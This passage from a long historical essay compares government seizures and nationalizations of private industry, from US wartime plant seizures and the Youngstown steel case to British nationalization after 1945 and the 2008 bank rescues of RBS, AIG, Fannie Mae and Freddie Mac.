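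The finding was easy to make. In *Executive Order 9496*, Roosevelt (1944) took over a group of plants around Toledo, Ohio. He closely followed the wording of the act, declaring that the plants could make articles the war effort required, that a labor disturbance had stopped some and threatened to stop others, and that the war effort would suffer.

### How many seizures, and how much changed

Roosevelt and Truman made roughly 60 seizures between 1941 and 1946, counting each order once regardless of how many plants it covered. Justice Felix Frankfurter later counted only twelve before the 1943 act, so most came after Congress had given the president express power over strikes. The act removed most of the legal risk, but it does not fully explain the increase, because the war had also grown and workers had become more restless.

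Labor disputes caused the great majority of the seizures, with unions defying the labor board in some cases and employers in others. The government usually sent an officer with a small staff, put up a notice and a flag, and told the company's managers to keep running the plant as government agents. Most seizures lasted weeks or months, but the Army held the S.A. Woods plant for about three years and brought in another manufacturer to run it.

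Managers were more likely to lose their jobs when they were the obstacle. In the summer of 1941 the United Auto Workers asked Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker in New Jersey, to recognize the union as the bargaining agent for the company's 650 workers. Two strikes and two apparent settlements followed before the government seized the plant, according to FEE, a foundation that promotes free markets. The Army returned it around the end of the year, after the board had replaced the company's president. In 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical because of late deliveries and returned it within weeks under new management.

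### Coal mines and a mail-order company

The coal seizure was much bigger. On May 1, 1943, Roosevelt seized the mines during a wage strike by about half a million miners. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes took charge of the mines, and the owners' managers ran them under the American flag. The miners struck again in June, while the government still held the mines, and once more after it returned them in October. Roosevelt seized the mines again on November 1. Ickes then negotiated a contract with the union's president, John L. Lewis, that paid miners for time spent traveling underground.

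The government decided what to pay the miners and left nearly everything else to the mine owners. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled that this seizure was still a taking that required compensation. It upheld an award of $2,241.26 to the Pewee Coal Company for losses it had suffered by following a labor board ruling.

The case for a wartime takeover was much weaker at Montgomery Ward, a Chicago retailer and mail-order company that sold clothes, farm equipment and household goods. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey a labor board order to extend a union contract. In April 1944 Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the Chicago operation, and soldiers carried Avery out when he wouldn't leave his office. The government returned the property two weeks later, but Avery still refused to follow the board's orders. In December the Army took over Ward properties in seven cities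 and stayed until October 1945.

In January 1945 a federal judge ruled against the second seizure of Montgomery Ward because the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 covered production, and a store distributes goods made by others. An appeals court disagreed by two votes to one, but the Army returned the property before the Supreme Court could rule. Officials argued that defiance by one employer would encourage others and so threaten war production everywhere. This argument had some merit, but it would have covered almost any business in the country.

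### The Defense Production Act of 1950

The 1943 seizure power expired in mid-1947. That year Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which let the president ask a court to halt a dangerous strike for up to 80 days. Members considered adding a seizure power but rejected it.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War with seven parts, called titles. It let four of them lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

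| Title | Original power | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority orders and allocation of materials | In force until December 11, 2026 |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production | In force until December 11, 2026 |
| IV | Price and wage ceilings | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labor disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
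| VI | Limits on consumer and real estate credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Definitions, voluntary agreements and other provisions | Mostly in force until December 11, 2026; voluntary agreements have no expiry date |

Title II of the Defense Production Act came closest to a general takeover power. It let the president requisition equipment, materials and the facilities needed to make them, provided that he paid for them, the need was immediate, he had no other source of supply, and he had first tried to obtain the property on fair terms. Title II has since lapsed, and the act is now mainly a way to direct and finance companies that stay in private hands. A company that willfully disobeys a priority order risks a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers risk up to a year in prison, but the president can no longer use the act to take the factory.

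Presidents have used the Defense Production Act's financing power heavily in recent years. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the act since fiscal year 2020, most of it for the pandemic. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. In April 2026 President Trump declared natural gas infrastructure essential to national defense so that he could finance more of it, and in October his administration said it would use the act to increase fuel refining and lower prices. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that experts doubted this would work.

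In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a tool for war mobilization into a way to subsidize favored industries. The criticism is fair about the definition of national defense, since cheaper gasoline has little to do with mobilization. But a subsidy isn't a takeover, so these uses are poor evidence that peacetime takeovers have become common.

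A voluntary agreement lets competing companies plan together for national defense with protection from antitrust law. The railroads' committee asked for this protection in 1917 but didn't get it. In June 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump used the power to form such agreements to bring munitions makers together, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The measure was mild, given that the government was worried about running out of missiles. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said he wanted the companies' advice on supply chain problems.

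### When the act expires

Most of the act has an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. Recent renewals have been short:

1. The act lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress extended it to January 30, 2026.
2. In December 2025 the annual defense bill moved the date to September 30, 2026.
3. In September 2026 the U.S. Congress moved it to December 11, 2026, in a bill to keep the government funded. The Senate had passed the bill by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

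The House has also passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2031, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). On November 17, after the midterm elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

The separate House bill that would limit priority orders to declared emergencies would make it easier to give companies money. It would raise the carryover limit for the act's fund from $750 million to $2 billion and drop the requirement that Congress pass a law before the government spends more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies for a single shortage. It would also set conditions on buying shares in companies.

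A lapse of the Defense Production Act would have limited effect. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to existing ones, but contracts already rated would keep their ratings. The rules on voluntary agreements and on reviewing foreign investment would also remain in force.

### The steel seizure of 1952

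Late in 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on a new contract. The Korean War was still under way, and the government controlled wages and prices. A federal board recommended a raise, which the union accepted. The companies refused unless they could raise prices by about $12 a ton, far more than price officials would allow. The union, which had already postponed its strike for 99 days, set a new date of April 9, 1952.

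Truman could have asked a court to delay the strike under the Taft-Hartley Act, but he disliked the law and thought the union had waited long enough. He could also have tried the requisition power in the Defense Production Act, but his lawyers thought it too slow. On April 8 he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The company presidents were to run them for the government, as the coal managers had done. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and promised to accept whatever it decided. Congress neither approved nor ended the seizure.

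The companies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court in less than a month. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this one. He also wrote that the president's command of the armed forces didn't allow him to take private property to settle a labor dispute at home.

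Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by two other justices. He pointed out that American troops were fighting and needed steel, and that Truman had kept production going only until Congress could act. His argument has some force because Congress had nearly two months to respond and did nothing. But if congressional inaction were enough to justify a seizure, a president could take any industry and keep it until both houses agreed to stop him.

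Truman returned the mills immediately, and the workers struck for 53 days. The settlement gave them most of what the board had proposed, and the companies got a price increase of $5.20 a ton.

### Justice Jackson's three categories

All six justices in the majority wrote separate opinions. Courts have relied most on the one by Robert Jackson, who as attorney general had defended the North American seizure eleven years earlier. He divided presidential actions according to what Congress had done:

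1. **Congress has authorized the action**, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and courts will rarely stop him.
2. **Congress is silent.** The president has only his own powers, but he and Congress may share authority in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The result depends on events more than on legal theory.
3. **Congress has opposed the action**, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its lowest, because he can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus whatever Congress has over the subject.

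Jackson thought Congress had opposed the steel seizure, because it had set procedures for strikes and for acquiring property and Truman had followed none of them. Several other justices also relied on Congress's refusal in 1947 to grant a seizure power. Truman might have won if Congress had never considered the question.

Truman's lawyers presented the North American seizure as their chief precedent. Jackson replied that the company had been under contract to supply the government, that the strike broke the union's own agreement, and that the owners had all but consented. He added that Congress had authorized the seizure of plants that refused government orders. But Congress hadn't addressed strikes, so the seizure fits better among those it had neither authorized nor forbidden. Jackson seems to have felt the awkwardness, since he also wrote that his earlier advocacy shouldn't bind him as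 a judge.

Congress had not clearly authorized the first coal seizure either, although it had declared war by then. Congress did clearly authorize the Toledo seizure of 1944 and federal control of the railroads in 1917. The Montgomery Ward seizure was hard to classify because its authorization depended on whether running a store counts as production.

### What an emergency declaration does

Truman had declared a national emergency over Korea in December 1950, but the declaration didn't help him in court. Declaring an emergency only lets a president use the emergency powers that Congress has already written into law.

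In 1973 a Senate committee counted about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president emergency powers. It also found that four national emergencies were still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933 and one that Truman had declared. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. In September 1978 the act ended the powers that rested on the old declarations. Presidents now have to name the statutes they intend to use, and an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

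The act also originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down such votes, which bypass the president, and in 1985 Congress changed the procedure to a resolution that the president can veto. Congress therefore needs two thirds of each house to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

### What a president can take today

A president who wanted to take over a private business now would have several statutes to choose from:

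- **Military suppliers.** A 1948 law modeled on Section 9 lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses an order for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. It doesn't require a war or a declared emergency.
- **Transport.** The 1916 power that Wilson used on the railroads is still law, but only in time of war. The government can also requisition American-owned ships in a declared emergency.
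- **Communications.** The president can take control of radio stations in a declared emergency, and of telephone and other wire networks in war or under threat of war.
- **Nuclear plants.** If Congress declares war or a national emergency, federal regulators can take back nuclear material and operate licensed plants.
- **Foreign property.** In a declared emergency the president can freeze foreign-owned assets, but he can take title to them only during armed hostilities or after an attack.
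- **Patents.** The government can use any patented invention at any time, and the owner can sue only for compensation.

None of these laws lets a president seize an American company because of a strike, a high price or a disagreement about policy. No president has seized an industry in a labor dispute since the steel case. The 1948 law is the broadest of the statutes outside wartime, but it applies only when a company has refused a military order, so it wouldn't cover a company whose products the armed forces had never asked for. Taking over such a company would require a new law, though Congress can act quickly when it believes there is an emergency, as it did in 1918, when it authorized Wilson to take over the telephone system about three weeks after he asked.

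## British nationalization after 1945

The British government took control of the country's coal mines in 1942 and owned them by 1947, whereas the United States government seized its country's mines several times in the 1940s and returned them every time. Between 1946 and 1949 the British government also acquired the railways, the overseas cable network, electricity and gas. Most of these industries went to public corporations, state-owned bodies with their own accounts and managers. In *The Nationalized Industries*, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) calculated that public corporations paid 0.5 percent of all income from employment in 1938, 0.7 percent in 1946 and 12.5 percent in 1952.

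Ownership of the industries that Britain nationalized after 1945 hardly changed during the war. The state bought them in peacetime, through ordinary acts of Parliament, after the Labour Party won a large majority in July 1945. But coal and the railways, the two biggest employers among them, had spent much of the war under state control. Britain had also controlled both industries during the First World War, but returned them to their owners afterward.

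### Control and return, 1914 to 1921

The British government took control of the railways in August 1914 under an 1871 act. The companies' general managers ran the lines together through a committee, and the government guaranteed the companies their 1913 net income. The government took over the South Wales coalfield in December 1916, after repeated labor disputes there, and the other coalfields early in 1917. The owners kept the mines and their managers, while an official called the Coal Controller set prices and decided where the coal went.

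Early in 1919 the miners' union threatened to strike for higher wages, a six-hour day and nationalization. Prime Minister David Lloyd George responded with a commission of inquiry under a judge, Sir John Sankey. To avert the strike, according to the TUC, the British federation of unions, the government let the miners choose half of the members. In March Sankey and three industrialists recommended a seven-hour day and a raise, and the union called off the strike. In June the 13 commissioners split four ways over who should own the mines:

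1. Sankey recommended state ownership.
2. The six members on the miners' side agreed, but wanted workers to have more say in management.
3. The three coal owners and two of the industrialists opposed it.
4. The third industrialist, Sir Arthur Duckham, proposed merging the mines into regional private companies with limited profits.

Seven of the 13 commissioners thus favored nationalization. Peacock and Wiseman cite the commission to show that the idea appealed to people outside the Labour Party, since its members could hardly be called Labour apologists. But the six commissioners on the miners' side included three union leaders and Sidney Webb, who had written Labour's program the year before. According to Hansard (1919), an MP complained in April that six commissioners had already endorsed nationalization although Sankey thought the evidence inadequate. Only Sankey's own conversion gives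 Peacock and Wiseman's point real support.

Lloyd George rejected nationalization in August 1919. He instead offered a plan closer to Duckham's, along with state ownership of the coal in the ground, which all four reports had recommended. A New Zealand newspaper, in Papers Past's *Coal in Britain*, guessed that the cost of buying the mines was the cabinet's main concern. Neither the miners nor the owners liked the offer, and Parliament passed only the points on which the commissioners had largely agreed, as a minister explained in Hansard (1921).

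The government gave up the mines on March 31, 1921, earlier than planned, because export prices had collapsed and control was costing it money. The owners immediately cut wages and locked out about a million miners for three months. The railways returned to their companies that August, and the government paid £60 million to settle wartime claims. Parliament, much like Congress in 1920, had concluded from the war that competition between railways was wasteful, and it merged about 120 of the companies into four regional ones from January 1923.

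Wartime control of coal and the railways did not lead to nationalization in 1921. The government depended on Conservative votes, the owners wanted their property back, and the miners were the only large group pressing for public ownership.

### What Parliament bought

Each nationalization act set a vesting date, on which the property passed to the state. The owners received interest-bearing, government-backed stock instead of cash.

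| Industry | Statute | Vesting date | Compensation stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946 | January 1, 1947 | £242 million |
| Overseas cables and wireless | Cable and Wireless Act 1946 | January 1, 1947 | Not in the table; price set by agreement or a tribunal |
| Railways and other transport | Transport Act 1947 | January 1, 1948 | £1,074 million for all transport up to 1962 |
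| Electricity | Electricity Act 1947 | April 1, 1948 | £341 million |
| Gas | Gas Act 1948 | May 1, 1949 | £189 million |

Parliament nationalized the Bank of England in 1946. The electricity and gas takeovers were partly a transfer within government, because local councils already owned many of the power stations and gasworks. The electricity boards took over £174 million of obligations to local authorities, according to Hansard's *Nationalisation compensation payments*.

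### Coal

In June 1942, with coal running short, the wartime coalition set up a Ministry of Fuel and Power. Its regional controllers could give orders to mine managers, but the managers still worked for the owners, who kept the mines and their finances. A levy on every ton went into a common fund that supported high-cost pits. The scheme was a compromise, and The Spectator's *The Fuel Debate* reports that Arthur Greenwood, speaking for Labour, was disappointed that it stopped short of nationalization.

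State control did not solve the coal problem. Output fell from about 227 million tons in 1938 to about 183 million in 1945, and more than 100,000 miners went on strike in the spring of 1944. Many young miners had left for the armed forces and better-paid factories, and from late 1943 the government had to conscript men into the pits.

Prime Minister Winston Churchill disliked nationalization, but in October 1943 he promised that control of the mines would continue after the war until Parliament decided the industry's future, either by agreement between the parties or after an election. Hugh Gaitskell, a junior minister, reminded MPs of this pledge in 1946, as Hansard's *Coal Industry Nationalisation Bill* records. The pledge meant that the owners would not get the mines back automatically, whereas American railroad owners would have got their railroads back under the Federal Control Act of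 1918.

According to Hansard (1945), the fuel minister, Gwilym Lloyd George, said in February 1945 that his powers would end when the emergency did. Emanuel Shinwell, a Labour MP and former union organizer, asked whether the emergency would last until the fuel problem was solved, and the minister agreed that it would. Shinwell replaced him within months and later took the nationalization bill through the House of Commons.

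The act gave the mines to a National Coal Board, whose members the minister appointed. Gaitskell described the board as a middle way between the Post Office, which a minister ran directly, and London's transport board, which ministers hardly controlled. The minister could give the board general directions and had authority over its large investments, but he was not supposed to interfere from day to day. Gaitskell said the board should produce as much coal as it could while covering its costs. According to Papers Past, Anthony Eden, for the Conservatives, feared that it would either overcharge consumers or need taxpayers' help.

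The price took longer to settle. After difficulties over compensation, the Ministry of Fuel and Power proposed sending the question to an arbitration tribunal. The tribunal worked out a single sum for all the collieries, £164.66 million, and valuers then divided it among districts and companies. It estimated the yearly net revenue that the industry could reasonably expect to sustain and multiplied it by a number of years:

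compensation = net maintainable revenue × years' purchase

At ten years' purchase, for example, a business that could sustain £100,000 a year would be worth £1 million. Owners could not freely sell their coal stock, because ministers feared that a rush of sales would depress the price of government bonds.

### The railways

The government took control of the four railway companies in September 1939, again through a committee of their general managers. From 1941 it paid them and London's transport board a fixed sum of about £43 million a year and kept the rest of their earnings. By 1943 they were earning more than twice that amount, so the British Treasury made a profit, unlike the US Treasury in the First World War. Some of the profit was only postponed spending, because the companies couldn't get the labor and materials to maintain their track and trains.

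The Transport Act gave the railways, canals, and London's buses and Underground to the British Transport Commission, which later also took over many long-distance trucking firms. Parliament based the price of the railways on their recent share prices. The shareholders protested, but Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), told MPs that the shareholders were giving up a poor collection of physical assets. The new stock they received also paid a guaranteed income, which some railway shares had not done for years.

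### Cable and Wireless

Dalton told MPs that Cable and Wireless ran 155,000 nautical miles of submarine cable and about 140 radio circuits (Hansard, 1946). The company originated in a 1928 imperial conference's decision to combine the empire's cable companies with the Post Office's long-distance radio stations, because cheap radio was taking the cables' customers. Governments wanted to keep the cables in business because they mattered to the armed forces, being harder for an enemy to intercept than radio. The new company had two government-appointed directors and had to consult an advisory committee on policy.

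According to Dalton, the state got its first shares in the company in 1938, in exchange for the radio stations, and they came to only 8.67 percent. This contradicts Gibbs, McCartney and Phillips, who write in *The Fundamentals of Public Ownership* that British governments acquired a dominant stake during the 1920s.

The company stayed in private hands during the war, but the war undermined the 1928 arrangement. Governments had assumed that nobody would open direct radio links in competition with the company, but wartime needs forced governments to do so themselves. Australia and the other dominions, the self-governing countries of the empire, had also come to dislike depending on a company that answered to shareholders in London. In May 1944 a council of Commonwealth governments called for a fundamental change, according to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. Lord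 Reith, the former head of the BBC, then toured the dominions for the coalition government. Under his plan, as described in Hansard (1949), each government would buy the company's assets in its own territory.

A Commonwealth conference endorsed public ownership in the summer of 1945, just as Labour came to power, and every government represented accepted its recommendations. The 1946 act transferred Cable and Wireless's shares to the British state and left the company's contracts with staff unchanged. The state had to pay for the 27.4 million shares it didn't already own, at a price based on net maintainable revenue. Oliver Lyttelton, the Conservative spokesman, declined to force a vote on the bill's final reading, according to Hansard's *Cable and Wireless Bill*. The Spectator's *Cable and Wireless* (1946) criticized the bill for not specifying who would run the service. In 1950 the Post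 Office took over the company's operations in Britain, and the company kept its business abroad.

### Did the war cause the takeovers?

Peacock and Wiseman make the best case that the war led to nationalization. Their theory of the displacement effect holds that wars and other upheavals push public spending up to a level from which it doesn't fully return, much like Higgs's later ratchet effect. They first thought nationalization didn't fit the theory, but changed their minds for two reasons. The war had worn out equipment in the mines and on the railways, so any government would have had to pay for repairs, and the government already had an apparatus of control. The war had also given voters a new respect for planning, which helped to elect Labour. Peacock and Wiseman thought the voters were mistaken, because running an economy for war is poor evidence of how to run it in peacetime.

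Their first reason is strong for coal and the railways. Their second is harder to accept if it means that the state had proved it could run industry. During the war the railways had coped well, but under their old managers, and the mines had produced less each year. Voters may have admired the war effort as a whole without judging either industry separately. It is also unclear whether they voted for nationalization in particular. Gaitskell said they had chosen it "emphatically", but opinion polls in 1945 showed that they cared far more about housing.

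Labour's commitment to public ownership was much older than the 1945 government. The party adopted common ownership as a long-term goal in 1918, in Clause Four of its constitution, and Hansard's *Nationalisation of Mines and Minerals* records a bill to nationalize the mines that a Labour MP introduced before the Second World War. According to *British industry, state intervention, Labour politics*, a history of the party's policy, Labour thinkers before 1914 believed that large private firms were efficient and objected mainly to their monopoly profits. Reports of waste and disorganization during the First World War persuaded them that private industry was inefficient too, and this became their main argument for public ownership. The party already wanted to nationalize the railways before that war, but the war gave it an argument that could persuade people who weren't socialists.

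The industries' long decline persuaded many moderates to support nationalization. Coal miners were locked out in 1921 and again for about seven months in 1926. Laws that encouraged mergers between mining companies had little effect, because the companies resisted and ministers wouldn't force them. In March 1945 a government committee of mining engineers, mostly from the companies themselves, reported that British pits had fallen far behind those of Germany and the Netherlands, and that only much larger units could catch up. The committee did not ask for nationalization, but it was hard to see who else would pay. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Jowitt, told the House of Lords that he supported the coal bill because of the facts of the industry and had no doctrinaire preconception (Hansard, 1946). As a Labour minister he had a political reason to say this, but Millward and Singleton (1995), in *The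 Political Economy of Nationalisation in Britain, 1920–1950*, also found that many moderate and well-informed groups had come to expect economic benefits from public ownership.

In 1938, before the war, a Conservative-dominated Parliament voted to nationalize the coal in the ground, as all four reports had recommended in 1919, and to pay its owners about £66 million. This makes it hard to argue that the state would have stayed out of coal without a war.

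Strategic concerns do little to explain the nationalization of the mines and railways, since the government could already direct both in wartime. They mattered most for the cables, which governments wanted to keep open whether or not they made money. Labour also had the smallest role in nationalizing Cable and Wireless, because the coalition and the dominions had done most of the work towards it before Labour took office.

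The war's effect differed by industry. It broke the old arrangement for overseas cables. In coal, it probably brought forward a nationalization that any Labour government with a majority would have carried out. Its effect on the railways is less certain, because private companies might have repaired them with government loans. Both world wars led to similar kinds of state control, but after the second, the Labour government elected in 1945 wanted to keep the industries and took them into public ownership.

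### Release after 34 years or more

The Conservatives returned to power in October 1951 and first targeted steel and trucking, where the economic case for public ownership was weaker. The state had taken over the steel companies only in February 1951, and Gibbs and colleagues list steel and electricity as the only growing, profitable industries that Labour nationalized. In 1953 Parliament ordered the sale of the steel companies and most of the state's trucking business. Public corporations' share of income from employment fell only from 12.5 percent in 1952 to 11.7 percent in 1954, because the Conservatives kept coal, the railways, electricity, gas and Cable and Wireless. Few investors would have wanted to buy the mines or the railways.

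Labour nationalized steel again in 1967 for £678 million, of which £110 million was for securities that the state agency in charge of the earlier sales still held. Margaret Thatcher's government sold the British Steel Corporation in 1988. In April 2025 ministers took control, but not ownership, of the successor company's plant at Scunthorpe.

Thatcher's government had started with businesses that were easier to sell. It sold just under half of Cable and Wireless in 1981 and the rest by the end of 1985, though it kept a special share that let ministers block certain changes to the company's rules. Coal took longer, because the mines depended on subsidies and the miners' union was powerful. The union lost a year-long strike against pit closures in 1985, and in December 1994 John Major's government sold the few remaining mines. The state still owns the unmined coal, which Parliament nationalized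 in 1938, before the war, and licenses it to mining companies through a public body, the Coal Authority.

A 1993 act broke up the railways. The state sold the track to a new company, Railtrack, and private companies won fixed-term contracts, called franchises, to run passenger trains. Railtrack went bankrupt in 2001, and Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track the next year. Official statisticians reclassified Network Rail as part of the public sector in 2014.

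The government first sold shares in Cable and Wireless about 34 years after nationalizing it, and sold the coal industry and the railways after nearly half a century. The sales followed the elections of 1951 and 1979, much as the purchases had followed the election of 1945, and were not prompted by the end of an emergency.

### The return of passenger rail

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising to return passenger trains to public ownership, and Parliament passed the Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act that November. The act made state operators the default. Previously they were a last resort when a franchise failed, and four train companies had already come under state control that way. The government mostly lets each company's contract expire and then gives the services to a state-owned operator, so it doesn't have to buy the company or pay compensation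 as it did in 1948. The pandemic had already shifted the financial risk of most services to the state, through contracts that replaced the franchises.

South Western Railway was the first to transfer, in May 2025. By February 2026 the state ran 8 of the 14 operators for which the transport department is responsible, according to Hendy's *Transfer of West Midlands Trains’ services into public ownership*. Govia Thameslink, the busiest, followed in May 2026 and Chiltern in September. Great Western is due to transfer on December 13, 2026, and Avanti West Coast on March 7, 2027, according to the transport department's *Great British Railways and the public ownership programme*. The department expects to finish by the end of 2027.

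A separate Railways Bill would combine the track and most passenger trains under one public company, Great British Railways. The bill was still before the House of Lords in mid-November 2026, and the company should start work about a year after it becomes law. Private companies will still run freight trains. The law firm Burges Salmon expects private finance to remain important for new passenger trains (*Investment, Delivery Models And Procurement*, Mondaq, 2026).

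In the Department for Transport's *Rail reform and Great British Railways* (2025), the transport secretary based the case for reform on delays, cancellations, poor value for money and the division of the railway among 17 organizations, not on a war or sudden crisis. Passengers had complained about most of these problems for years before Labour had the votes to act.

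## Bank rescues, the pandemic and the energy shock, 2008 to 2022

Between 2008 and 2022, Western governments faced three emergencies that did not come from a war of their own. Banks ran short of money in 2008, Covid-19 arrived in 2020, and in 2022 Russia cut off most of Germany's gas after invading Ukraine. Governments took over very large companies in the banking and gas crises. In the pandemic, by far the deadliest of the three, they took over very little and mostly used orders, contracts and loans.

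### Northern Rock and Royal Bank of Scotland

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender in the north of England that relied on short-term borrowing in financial markets. Those markets froze in August 2007. In September, depositors queued outside its branches after learning that it had asked the Bank of England for help. The government guaranteed their savings, and the Bank of England lent about £25 billion. Ministers then spent five months looking for a private buyer. When nobody offered terms they could accept, they took a bill through Parliament in three days, and the state acquired all the shares on February 22, 2008.

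A long-standing wish for public ownership can't explain this, because the Labour Party had dropped its commitment to common ownership in 1995 and ministers had tried hard to avoid nationalizing the bank. The shareholders received nothing, because the act required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its support, without which the bank was bankrupt. Shareholders challenged this rule as far as the European Court of Human Rights and lost in 2012. By then the state had sold the healthy part of the bank to Virgin Money for £747 million up front, about half of what it had put into that part. It sold the last of the old mortgages in 2021.

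Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was much larger. On October 7, 2008, its chairman told the finance minister, Alistair Darling, that it would run out of money within hours. The Bank of England kept it going with secret loans, and six days later the government announced that it would buy new shares. Existing shareholders could buy them first but took less than 1 percent, so the state ended up with 58 percent of the bank. It eventually put in £45.5 billion, and its stake peaked at 84 percent.

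The government replaced the chief executive but left managers to run the bank, and it put the shares in a separate company that was supposed to act like an ordinary investor. Ministers still pressed the bank on bonuses and on lending to small businesses. The state began selling its shares in 2015, at a loss, and sold the last of them on May 30, 2025. It recovered about £35 billion, roughly £10.5 billion less than it had paid.

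The 2008 law gave ministers a power to take over banks that expired after a year, but Parliament replaced it with the Banking Act 2009, which has no end date. Officials can now sell a failing bank, run it through a temporary company or put it into public ownership without a declared emergency. The state kept this power after returning the banks it had taken over, which is consistent with the ratchet effect.

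### AIG and the Starr lawsuit

The American insurer AIG had sold what amounted to insurance on mortgage securities. As the securities lost value, its customers demanded cash that it didn't have. According to the appeals court opinion in *Starr International Company v. US* (Prost, 2017), AIG was on the brink of bankruptcy when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion, the largest loan of its kind up to then. AIG had to pay 12 percent interest and give the government 79.9 percent of its equity, and its board agreed on September 16, 2008, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Starr International Co. v. United States*.

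The investment bank Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt the day before the US government offered to rescue the insurer AIG, after officials decided that they couldn't lawfully lend Lehman enough. AIG's directors therefore had a recent example of what refusal would mean. Manufacturers in the world wars could hold out for better terms because they were healthy enough to keep trading without a deal, but AIG's only alternative was a bankruptcy in which shareholders would probably have lost everything.

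The government installed a new chief executive at AIG. It sold its last shares in December 2012 and made a profit of $22.7 billion on the whole rescue. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, had sued in 2011, claiming more than $25 billion. It argued that the Federal Reserve's emergency power allowed the Fed to lend money and charge interest, but not to take ownership of the borrower. WLF (2017), a free-market legal group that supported the suit, added that AIG was the only big borrower that had to give up equity. Not all the other big borrowers were about to fail that week, which explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all.

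In 2015 the trial judge agreed that the government had acted illegally and found the terms needlessly harsh. But he awarded nothing, because without the loan the shares would have been worthless. Similar reasoning left Northern Rock's owners with nothing, although the British takeover was legal. According to Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), the appeals court threw out the ruling on the equity stake because that claim belonged to AIG, so the shareholders had no right to bring it. AIG's board had already decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 26, 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

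The courts have not settled whether the Federal Reserve could legally take 79.9 percent of AIG. Congress made the question less important in 2010, when it barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency power to rescue a single failing company. It also gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation the power to take control of a failing financial company whose collapse would endanger the system. The agency must wind the company up, so it can't use this power to keep a company in business, as the government did with AIG.

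### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, package them into securities and guarantee that investors will get their money. Congress created both companies, but private shareholders owned them. Most of the detail here comes from *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015), a Federal Reserve study that is broadly favorable to the rescue. The two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages in 2008. They lost $14.2 billion in the year to June, and their combined capital of $54.1 billion was only about 1 percent of the mortgage risk they carried.

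In July 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for the power to invest unlimited sums in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. He told senators that if people knew he had a bazooka in his pocket, he might never have to take it out. Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, and the president signed it on July 30. On September 6 the regulator placed both companies in conservatorship.

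The July law mattered more for the money it made available than for the power to take control. Regulators had been able to put the companies into conservatorship since 1992 but had no funds to support them. The new law let the Treasury invest in the companies until the end of 2009 if the secretary found that there was an emergency and the companies agreed to the terms. It also created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and allowed it to put the companies into receivership, a process for winding up a failed company.

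The boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both consented to the conservatorship. Their consent is weak evidence of free choice, because the regulator could have acted without it and the law protected directors who agreed from shareholder lawsuits. Unlike AIG, the companies could argue that on paper they still had more capital than the law required. But Frame and colleagues argue convincingly that they were insolvent in substance. Freddie Mac's liabilities would have exceeded its assets without tax credits that it could use only if it returned to profit.

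According to FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*, the conservator holds the powers of the managers, boards and shareholders, and has the final say over all operations. The companies' staff still do the daily work. The Treasury put in $187.5 billion between 2008 and 2011 in return for senior preferred stock, which ranks ahead of the other shares, and warrants to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock for almost nothing. Frame and colleagues report that officials chose 79.9 percent to keep the companies' debts off the government's balance sheet.

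The US Treasury had not exercised its warrants for common stock in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by 2015, and it still held them a decade later. It controlled every decision at the two companies without taking up that stock, whereas the British government owned most of RBS's shares but left most decisions to the bank's managers.

Conservatorship was supposed to be temporary but has now lasted more than 18 years, partly because officials chose it over receivership in 2008. Under receivership, the law would have required them to sell the replacement company within two years, or five at most. Conservatorship had no deadline, and the agreement with the Treasury bars the regulator from ending it without the Treasury's approval, except to begin a receivership.

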